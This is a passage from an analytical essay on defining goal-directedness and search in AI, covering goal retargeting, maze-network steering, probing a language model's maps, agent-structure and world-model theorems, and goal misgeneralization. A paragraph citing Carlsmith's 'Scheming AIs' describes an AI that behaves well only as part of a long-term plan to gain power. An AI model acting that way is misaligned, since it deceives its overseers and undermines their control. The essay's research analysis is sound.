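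The planning mouse meets Mark Xu's definition. Its goal is a single condition, "the cheese is on this square", and it could trace and compare routes in the same way for other conditions. The table mouse doesn't meet it. To send that mouse to the corner opposite the cheese, we would have to rewrite all sixty rows, because in an open grid every move towards the cheese is a move away from that corner. A table with nearly four million rows would be even harder to rewrite.

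### Search without a goal, and a goal without search

A system can search without having a goal of its own. A car's navigation program compares routes to whatever address the driver enters, and has no destination until the driver enters one. A network might contain a similar subroutine that other parts call with a different problem each time. Finding that subroutine would show that the network searches, but not what goal the network as a whole has.

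A system can also pursue a goal without searching. A thermostat with a dial stores a target temperature, and a simple rule compares this with the room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. We can change the target without changing the rule. The thermostat meets Mark Xu's definition only if this rule counts as an optimisation process. The rule counts if we include what Demski calls control, but not if we require selection among candidates.

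In the Sokoban network, the two parts don't separate, because the same numbers store a route and its strength.

### Replacing the goal

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes "retargeting the search" as a way to make AI systems safe. Researchers would find the AI's internal search process and its internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and connect the two so that this concept becomes the search's target. The proposal assumes that the AI has a retargetable search and concepts that roughly match ours. We can also use the operation to test whether an AI's search is separable from its goal.

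Suppose a system's policy comes from a process *E* acting on a stored goal *g*, so that π = *E*(*g*). We replace *g* with a new goal *g*′ and leave *E* unchanged. If the system then achieves *g*′ about as well as it achieved *g*, it is retargetable. The new goal may be harder, so it would be fairer to compare the edited system with a similar one that had pursued *g*′ from the start.

A commenter objected that search often depends on shortcuts tailored to its goal. For example, A* search adds the length of a route so far to an estimate of the distance left, and extends the route with the lowest total. If the goal moves but the program still estimates distances to the old goal, it will waste time searching there. Wentworth replied that a program can generate such estimates automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, it gets the straight-line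 distance, which is a usable estimate for any pair of points. He expects a general search process to contain methods like this and shortcuts that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

Other shortcuts are harder to transfer to a new goal. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal concerned its number of pawns instead, the search would still run, but its endgame tables and its estimates of which moves are likely to win would be useless. Building equally good shortcuts for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process.

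It is also unclear which search to retarget. A system may repeatedly call the same search to solve smaller problems, and it would stop working if we gave every call the same final goal. Wentworth would change only the outermost call and let that call continue to set its own subproblems. The first commenter accepted that this could work for a system built that way, but still expected search to play a minor role in real systems, which would rely more on habits suited to their training.

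They disagreed about people for the same reason. Wentworth thought that with good enough tools we could retarget an adult human, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks. For example, one of his colleagues had found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and resolved neighbours' complaints about a party. But Wentworth also thought that most people act mainly from habit, so someone whose search we had fixed on a single target would be very different from a normal human. The edit would then change the person's goal and also give search a larger role in their behaviour.

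A successful replacement is therefore good evidence of a separable goal, but a failure could mean that there is no separable goal, that the shortcuts are specific to the old goal, or that we edited the wrong part.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the picture behind retargeting as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes the system's model of the world and its ability to work out how to achieve a goal. Carlsmith calls a system with this structure cleanly goal-directed. A messily goal-directed system instead gets its apparent goals from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, so it is hard to separate its goals from its beliefs and abilities.

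He considers this a spectrum and places people somewhere in the middle. They can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task, but they may also want a biscuit only when they walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts may fail in another market. Training in a narrow range of situations, with limited time to think, could favour instincts in AI systems too.

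One of Carlsmith's examples shows why replacing a goal might not be enough. Bob and Fred, who are equally intelligent and fit, apply for the same job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's distress will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Bob's values affect what he notices and how he moves, so changing only his final goal to Fred's might not make him as good a worker as Fred.

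The same point applies to training. If goals and abilities are mixed together, gradient descent can't give a model a new goal through one small change and have all its old abilities serve that goal immediately. It may also have to change the model's habits and patterns of attention. Carlsmith thinks an AI that behaves well only as part of a long-term plan to gain power may need a cleaner structure than one that is simply helpful, because it has to be ready to drop its good habits when the plan requires it.

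Messy systems can still be dangerous, and people are an example. Carlsmith also says he isn't fully clear about the distinction between clean and messy systems, and warns that it is easy to confuse levels of description. Even the cleanest goal-directed program consists of small operations that don't look goal-directed on their own. The distinction is most useful when we can identify an edit that should work on a clean system and fail on a messy one.

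### Redirecting the maze network

Mini and colleagues tried such edits on the maze network. They first examined its behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would.

The straight-line distance from the fork in the maze to the cheese seemed to affect whether the network went to the cheese, even when the number of steps stayed the same. An efficient route-finder would use only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearby cheese activates the network's goal of going to it, much as walking past a biscuit jar activates a desire for biscuits.

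They then replaced the activations of the eleven channels that track the cheese with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network largely through the location of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, or the second figure would be close to zero.

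Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the network by removing the cheese and trying to send the mouse to each square. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one activation in a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every move had a probability equal to the average score, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time with the single edit and 2.6 per cent with all eleven channels edited.

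Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to target, although editing improved the odds at every distance. The edits seem to have competed with the network's tendency to go to the corner.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also made a vector for the top right corner by comparing activations in a maze with a path to the extreme corner and a maze without one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make it less likely. If each vector simply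 controlled the strength of a goal, both adding and subtracting it should change the network's behaviour.

These experiments may also not have changed a goal at all. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that the vector contains information about where the cheese is. If we make a mouse think the cheese is in another corner, it will go to the wrong place, but it will still want cheese. To give it a new goal, we would have to make it look for something else or avoid cheese.

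One could reply that the goal is a location, and that the early layers find the cheese and pass its position to the later layers, which steer towards whatever position they receive. The position is a belief if we describe the whole network as a cheese-seeker, and a goal if we describe only its later layers. Mark Xu's definition requires the network to be separable into two parts but doesn't specify where to divide it. On either description, the redirection was only partial and several parts of the network influenced where it went, so the network falls towards the messy end of Carlsmith's spectrum.

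### Classifying a model by its activations

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general, without looking for a particular goal. Their definition compares two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose its actions at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it:

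*G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

These probabilities are too hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives the reward method a probability of *p*, the score is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. They also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves, because a policy has to look further ahead to do well on them.

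The first tests used small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful indicator of goal-directedness was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and could reach more states.

For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for sparse rewards. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token of a solution and others on only one or ten tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, and tested it on copies trained on different problems. It correctly rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then those with feedback on every token.

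The classifier evidently detects something about how the models learned, but this may not be goal-directedness. A model that gets feedback on one token per solution also gets much less feedback overall, so the classifier may be measuring how much fine-tuning has changed the model. The choice of tokens could matter too. The paper describes them as random, but the selection function takes the last ones, which in a maths solution often contain the answer. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish how goal-directed a model is, and present their results as preliminary.

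The classifier reads activations, but it doesn't test Mark Xu's definition because it locates neither a goal nor a process that pursues one. Xu and Rivera base their own definition on Dennett's intentional stance and describe it as agnostic about internal structure. They use a model's internals as evidence of a behavioural property.

### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for something more specific in GPT-OSS-20B, a map of the grid in which the model was moving an agent towards a goal. The map their probes recovered was blurred, and often marked several squares around the true positions of the agent and the goal. Even on 15-by-15 grids, though, the square rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one. The map showed walls poorly, and its overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned about its move.

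A goal-directed system can make a bad move because its internal map is wrong. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This figure needs a comparison, because even a map with the goal in a random place would make some wrong moves look right. In an open grid, up to two of the four moves may bring the agent closer to the goal. Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse rate. Of the moves that were wrong by the map, 86.6 per cent were right on the real grid for 7-by-7 grids, and 61.1 per cent for 15-by-15 grids. Together with the model's accuracy, these figures imply that on the smallest grids about nine moves in every hundred were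 right only on the real grid and about one was right only on the map. On the largest grids, there were about thirteen of each.

On small grids, the model must encode information about the grid that the probe doesn't recover. On large grids, the decoded map explains as many of the disputed moves as the real grid does, which is better evidence that the model acts on something like that map. The researchers got higher accuracy by considering up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. Some of that improvement is automatic, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

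They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to produce all ten at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent from those recorded afterwards. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3 per cent, from activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would give 25 per cent for one move and about 0.1 per cent for five. Random guessing is easy to beat, since a path through a grid often continues in the same direction, but the results do suggest that the activations contain a rough plan.

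None of this shows that the model uses the map or the plan that the decoders found. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's move only by editing every layer at once, and all 456 of their single-layer attempts failed. Editing every layer replaces everything the model has computed about the grid, which is much like giving it a different prompt, so the result tells us little about where the information is. The model may store the same information in many places, or retrieve it from the grid in the prompt when needed. There is stronger evidence that the maze network uses its channels, because changing them alone often changed the move.

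Using information about a goal's location is also different from having the goal. GPT-OSS-20B tried to reach the goal square because the prompt contained that instruction. The prompt works somewhat like a goal slot, since a user can write a different task in it. But a model that accepts new goals as input, as the navigation program does, need not have a stable goal of its own.

Other influences seemed to compete with the prompt. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door that blocked its path, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Replacing the model's representation of the goal square might therefore not change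 its tendency to move towards keys.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes because very different mechanisms can implement the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A probe that learned to detect cheese-seeking in a mouse that follows smell could fail on one that plans, and even a single mouse might have several ways of finding cheese.

This is a serious problem for a universal detector, such as the one Xu and Rivera hope to develop. It is less serious for Mark Xu's definition, which requires only that we can find a goal and a process in each cheese-seeker, even if they store their goals differently. Similarly, programs can sort a list in many ways, but we can still check whether a particular program sorts by swapping neighbouring items. However, researchers may have to investigate every system from scratch.

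They would also need to limit what counts as finding a goal. If any pattern in the activations may represent the goal, however complicated the translation, then Sutter and colleagues' result applies again, and almost any network can match almost any algorithm. Retargeting helps because the edit has to work in situations we did not use to find it.

The objection from externalism is that a goal may depend partly on facts outside the system. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In another, an astronaut is travelling to the Evening Star and doesn't realise that it is Venus. In both cases, the system's internals don't contain the full description of the goal.

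Suppose two identical mice both look for yellow things. One lives where the only yellow things are pieces of cheese, and the other lives where the only yellow things are lemons. We might say that the first mouse's goal is to find cheese and the second's is to find lemons, but we couldn't learn this by examining their brains. Observing what they would do in every possible situation wouldn't help either, because their policies are also identical. A definition that assigns them different goals must refer to where they live or what they learned from. Externalism is therefore no reason to prefer a purely behavioural definition to a mechanistic one.

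In practice, we could describe the internal goal as "find something yellow" and study separately what that goal leads to in each environment. This description would be enough to predict that the first mouse would run to a lemon if it saw one. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the mouse really wants cheese and would be running to the lemon by mistake.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that there has to be an internal goal. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that brain activity in mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If AI systems work in a similar way, researchers looking for stored goals may find none, even in a system that reliably achieves goals. Such a system would not be goal-directed under Mark Xu's definition, and many people would take that as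 a reason to reject the definition.

### The test on a thousand networks

To support their argument about multiple realisability, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in practice.

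Goal-directedness is hard to detect from raw weights because very different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* will multiply it by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3, −2 and −3, or 6 and 1. If one task requires multiplying by 6 and another by −6, and positive and negative values of each weight are equally common in both tasks, neither weight alone gives any information about the task. The sign of their product identifies the task, but no linear classifier can recover that sign from the two separate weights.

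A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply two weights, but this is much harder with larger networks. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Ten hidden neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a thousand examples cover very few of them. In a linear network, we could avoid this problem by multiplying the layers together into a single set of weights, which would give the network's boundary between the two clouds.

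If the networks had no hidden layer, their weights would already show this. A classifier's failure would then suggest that similar lines had solved both tasks, so the networks also behaved alike and the classifier had little to find. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of classifier may explain their result, but they see the agreement between the linear and non-linear versions as evidence against this.

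We could probably have identified the task without reading the raw weights. If the two groups of networks responded differently to some points, we could have fed them those points and compared their answers. We could also have trained a classifier on their activations or outputs for a shared set of inputs. That would have been closer to the methods of Xu and Rivera, Arghal and colleagues, and Mini and colleagues, none of whom tried to read goals from raw weights.

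These networks also probably didn't have goals. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights and produces a label. It has no process that pursues anything, and it isn't goal-directed by Mark Xu's definition. The experiment is a reasonable warning against expecting a simple classifier to identify a network's purpose from its weights. A better test of the mechanistic definition would use networks that reach different targets in the same mazes, and check whether researchers can find each network's target and replace it.

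## Whether goal-directed behaviour implies goal-directed mechanism

A system can behave as though it has a goal without containing one, so it matters whether we define goal-directedness by behaviour or by mechanism. The mouse with the complete table, for example, behaves just like a planning mouse but compares no routes and stores no goal. A big enough table can reproduce any finite behaviour. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length, and argued that it would not be intelligent however well it talked.

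Such tables are practical only for tiny tasks. In a grid of *n* by *n* squares, there are *n*²(*n*² − 1) ways to place the mouse and the cheese, and each of the other *n*² − 2 squares can be open or walled. The table therefore needs

*n*²(*n*² − 1) × 2^(*n*² − 2)

rows. Each row records one of four moves, which takes two bits.

| Grid | Rows | Memory for the moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 by 4 | 3.9 million | 1 megabyte |
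| 5 by 5 | 5.0 billion | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 6 by 6 | 22 trillion | 5.4 terabytes |
| 8 by 8 | 1.9 × 10²² | 4.6 billion terabytes |

A program that plans routes hardly grows as the grid gets larger. Its instructions are the same for every grid, and it has to track only 64 squares on the largest one.

The table also grows with time if the mouse can't see the whole grid. Suppose the mouse senses only which of the four neighbouring squares are open, and the walls shift at random. It then gets one of 16 possible observations at each step, and the best move may depend on all of them so far. A table for ten steps would need more than a trillion rows. So behaviour might determine mechanism among systems small enough to build, even though it doesn't always.

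### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes one possible form of an answer, which he calls a selection theorem. We would start with a large class of systems, discard those that don't behave like agents, and prove something about the structure of the rest.

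In early 2024, Alex Altair led a team that tried to make the question precise. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he describes agent structure as a combination of a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that determines which outcome the system prefers.

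Altair takes a class of policies and a class of environments, and runs every policy in every environment. Each policy is scored on its performance across all the environments after a given number of steps, and only the high scorers are kept. These still include lookup tables, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. A table is in some sense the longest way to write down a behaviour. A shorter policy that does equally well must exploit some regularity, and the hope is that this requires agent structure.

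Altair needs all three assumptions. If the environments were too similar, a simple rule could do well in all of them. For example, a mouse that always keeps to the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. The required performance has to be high, and the test long, because Altair expects agents to outperform heuristics only over time. The limit on program length excludes lookup tables, but it must still allow at least one real agent, so it can't be too tight, since a ten-line program can't do much.

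Ideally, Altair could calculate the least agent structure a network must contain from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. He doesn't claim to have a theorem, or even a conjecture, because most of the terms still lack definitions. Some policies may also perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

The smell mouse shows one way the idea could fail. Its reflex is shorter than any planning program, so a limit on length favours it. Only environments where the reflex fails, such as those with walls that smells can pass through, would rule it out. For large networks, the limit may not exclude much. As Vendrov noted, networks have far more weights than they need, so a limit high enough to allow such a network would also allow an enormous collection of heuristics.

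We could save the conjecture by counting agent structure in the process that produced the system, as well as in the system itself. The only practical way to fill in the table might be to run a planner in every situation and copy its moves, and the agent structure would then be in the table's history. But every trained network has gradient descent in its history, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a search. The revised conjecture would therefore be true of every trained network, and we couldn't use it to learn what any of them contains.

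### Mark Xu's conjectures

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* divides the question into smaller ones. Its main conjecture is that an agent whose behaviour is goal-directed will also be goal-directed in its mechanism, which for Mark Xu means that it separates into a goal and a process pursuing it. The other conjectures concern these two parts:

- An agent that tends to achieve its goal has an explicit optimisation process. If it achieves the goal efficiently, this process applies a lot of optimisation power, and if it achieves the goal reliably, the process is robust.
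- An agent that appears to have a goal from a narrow range of likely ones represents that goal explicitly. If the goal generalises as we would like, the agent formulates it in high-level concepts. If the goal is large in scale and covers a long period, it is simple.

Mark Xu proposes all of these conjectures only "given certain assumptions", and suggests that the goals may need to be complicated enough and the environment diverse enough. He doesn't mention a limit on memory, but the main conjecture needs one, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would be a counterexample for any finite set of environments. The conjectures about optimisation apply only to agents that achieve their goals, so they also assume some competence. A commenter broadly agreed with them, at least for sufficiently competent and general agents.

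One group of conjectures can hold without the other. The thermostat with a dial stores a goal without searching. The Sokoban network does search, but it doesn't explicitly represent its preference for short routes, so it is good evidence for the conjecture about optimisation and some evidence against the one about represented goals.

Mark Xu also asks whether a grab-bag of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments, and whether simple goals are easier to approximate with heuristics. If they are, the second group has a problem, because simple goals are the easiest to infer from behaviour but would also be the ones an agent least needs to represent.

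### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Nobody has proved these conjectures, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have proved a theorem about the world model, another of the parts in Altair's description. *General agents contain world models* shows that the policy of any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby claimed something similar in 1970 with their good regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues object that the older proof shows only that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, which might do the same thing in every state.

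The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. An experimenter gives the agent a goal, which may require it to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also be defined so that achieving either of two sequences is enough.

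The agent has to be competent at every goal up to some depth *n*:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. The definition also requires the agent's policy to be deterministic, but places no other conditions on the agent's design or training.

To see how the proof works, suppose a mouse on icy ground tries to step right, and we want to estimate the probability that it lands on the square it was aiming for. We give it a goal that involves trying this step ten times, returning to the same starting square before each attempt. If the mouse's very first move is up, it succeeds if at most *k* of the ten steps work, and if its first move is down, it succeeds if more than *k* work. A competent mouse will usually choose the first move that is more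 likely to succeed. We increase *k* until the mouse moves up, and call that value *k*\*. Our estimate of the probability is (*k*\* − ½)/10.

If the true probability is 0.75, there is a 53 per cent chance that more than seven steps will work, and a 24 per cent chance that more than eight will. The best possible mouse moves down when *k* is 7 and up when it is 8, so our estimate is 7.5/10 = 0.75. The exact match is lucky, because we would get the same estimate for any true probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. A mouse with a δ of 0.2 might also move up when *k* is 7, since moving up has a 47 per cent chance of success, which is more than four fifths of the 53 per cent chance for moving down. Our estimate would then be 0.65.

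With more attempts, the estimate becomes more precise. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one, so ten attempts have a depth of 21. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For our mouse, with a δ of 0.2, the error is at most 0.15 at a depth of 21, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Even modest success at very long tasks requires accurate information about the environment. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at a depth of 1,001 its policy still determines the probability to within 0.06.

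The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 can be as large as about 0.0045, even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the true probability, so a competent agent might act as though the event never happens.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach a goal state, but not how likely. If all its actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probability of reaching any particular state. The same policy is therefore optimal in environments with completely different probabilities, and Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure could recover the probabilities from the policy.

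Only agents with longer-term goals must have this information about their environment. This gives some support to the commenter on Mark Xu's post who regarded far-sightedness as a feature of internal structure.

### No goal and no search

The algorithm that recovers the model uses only the agent's first moves. It would recover the same model from a table that listed the agent's move for every goal and history, so it can't be used to distinguish that table from a planner. The theorem is about behaviour, despite the word "contain" in the paper's title. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

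They add that the agent's activations must encode the model too, because the activations determine the policy. But to obtain even one probability, someone has to give the agent many different goals and combine its answers. That probability may not exist anywhere inside the agent, just as the counter doesn't contain the result of its rounding until it has counted that far.

The agent also doesn't need a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies each one, as a driver gives an address to a navigation program. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. In planning, we know the world model and the goal and work out the policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, we know the policy and the world model and infer the goal. Their algorithm uses the policy and the goal to infer the world model. Someone who watches an unfamiliar system may know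 only its policy. For example, a mouse that runs to an empty corner may want to be in the corner, or it may want cheese and believe that the cheese is there.

The goals used in the proof also require very little navigation skill. They have no deadline, so a mouse wandering at random would eventually return to its starting square. The difficult part is choosing the right bet. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that an agent can't bet well on how often something happens without information about how often it happens. That is less surprising than the title suggests, though it is useful to know how much information the agent needs.

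Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in random environments with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities at a depth of 50 fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Each agent planned with an explicit world model it had learned. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the results are good evidence that it can recover a world model from behaviour. But they don't show whether agents trained without an explicit model would develop one.

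*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state. A random agent has to meet a stricter standard, with δ below one half. A mouse that tossed a coin to choose its first move would win half its bets whatever *k* is. That is always at least half as often as the best mouse, but its choices would reveal nothing about the ice. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 attempts, a true probability of 0.75 and a δ of 0.2, the greatest possible error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal, since goals that combine just two alternatives are enough.

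Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also uses bets, but requires only that the agent does well on average. This requirement fits the agents in the experiment better, because they failed completely at some goals. Nayebi also proves that an agent that can't see everything that matters needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the hidden part. This result is closer to a claim about mechanism, because the agent must carry the memory from one step to the next, but it doesn't imply that the agent has a goal or compares plans.

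*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent isn't competent at every relevant goal, we can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. The policy fits both models, so we can't use it to determine which is true. The paper argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain decisive points, such as bottlenecks they have to pass through, and guarantees the accuracy of the recovered model only there. This is compatible with the low average errors that Richens and colleagues found, but we can't tell from an average which of the recovered probabilities to trust.

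### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Bellot and colleagues start from more favourable assumptions, namely that an AI has a world model, that we know its goal, and that it always chooses the action it believes is best. Even then, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do after its environment changes, as with the medical AI choosing between treatments A and B for patients taking a second drug.

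In the records from the original environment, 40 per cent of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. B worked for all of them and A for half, so B's successes exceeded A's by 20 per cent of all patients. But nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that A would work for all of them and B for none, so the lowest advantage it could attribute to B over A is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The same calculation for A gives −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Since neither number is positive, we can't use the records to rule out either treatment.

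If 90 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's advantage would be at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so we could be sure the AI would not choose A. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

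An AI that has learned a slightly different goal is even harder to predict. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, by which at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy on the doctors' measure are also healthy. The lowest possible advantages become −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both fall to −1, the lowest value possible, so we learn nothing from the records.

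This is all consistent with the theorem about world models. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities that hold in an environment where the agent is already competent, and those probabilities don't determine what would happen if someone changed the environment. An agent could achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which of two variables causes the other. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

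The best-known example of behaviour that fits more than one goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

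The agent had learned to handle unfamiliar levels, so its behaviour was competent and general. But in training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event. MEG depends on the situations a system encounters, so on the training levels it would have given the two goals much the same score. Bellot and colleagues' reasoning leads to a similar result. The coin was never in the middle of a level during training, so the training records can't rule out either choice when it is placed there.

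*Behavior versus structure* gives this kind of failure as a reason to care about mechanism. It argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not generalise, whereas agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general. CoinRun only partly supports this. If the agent contained a planner aimed at the end of the level, we could expect it to keep overcoming new obstacles, but it would still miss the coin. If we found a planner, we could expect the agent to remain competent, though we would also have to find its goal to know what it would be competent at.

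Running past the coin doesn't show that the agent had a planner or a goal either. It might have represented the end of the level as a target and worked out how to get there, or it might have had one reflex for moving right and another for jumping when something was in the way. Moving the coin can't distinguish these possibilities, because both lead the agent past it. A level in which the only route to the end first goes left would be a better test. Altair and Mark Xu both assume varied environments, but the CoinRun levels were varied too. The environments have to vary in ways that would make different mechanisms behave differently, and the experimenter has to think of those ways first.

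## Which definition is easier to formalise

When people call one definition easier to formalise than another, they might mean that it is easier to write down exactly, that its result is easier to compute for a real system, or that it is easier to show that it captures what people meant. A definition can be exact without being much use. On the CoinRun training levels, for example, a behavioural measure could have given the agent an exact score for pursuing the coin, but nobody could have told from the score that the agent would later run past it.

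*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* considers a definition on which any behaviour that maximises some utility function is goal-directed. This definition is easy in two of these senses, because it can be written in one sentence and applied without any computation, since every behaviour satisfies it. The post rejects it because it doesn't capture the behaviours that people worry about.

In *Research agenda*, Jenner proposes two checks for a definition of good abstractions, which work just as well for definitions of search and goal-directedness. The definition should cover the examples we already know, and it shouldn't produce nonsensical ones. He would be especially pleased if it also produced sensible examples nobody had thought of. He adds that experiments eventually become vital, because without them we can only compare a definition with our intuitions.

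| Definition | Writing it exactly | Computing its verdict | Showing that it captures what was meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness by behaviour | Done several times, using policies and utility functions | Possible in small worlds where we can run other policies | Hard, because exact measures disagree about the same system |
| Goal-directedness by mechanism | Not done, because we lack a rule for separating the goal from the process | Possible for one system at a time, if we can find a goal to replace | Mixed, because some systems may reach goals without storing them |
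| Search | Done for particular algorithms, but not for search in general | Possible in some small networks, after a separate study of each | Easier for textbook algorithms, but people dispute thermostats and gradient descent |

For search, we can also make our own test cases. Jenner suggests using Tracr, which compiles a program into transformer weights, and checking whether we can recover the program's structure from the network. If we compiled a breadth-first search, we would know that the network searches, so a definition that didn't count it as search would be wrong. We could test a mechanistic definition of goal-directedness similarly by compiling a planner with a stored goal. A definition that passed these tests might still fail on trained networks, which may be much less tidy than compiled ones.

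### The case for behaviour

The best argument for starting with behaviour is that exact behavioural measures already exist and need no theory of a system's internals. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues judged that behavioural approaches were more tractable for the time being, because reverse-engineering neural networks was still at an early stage.

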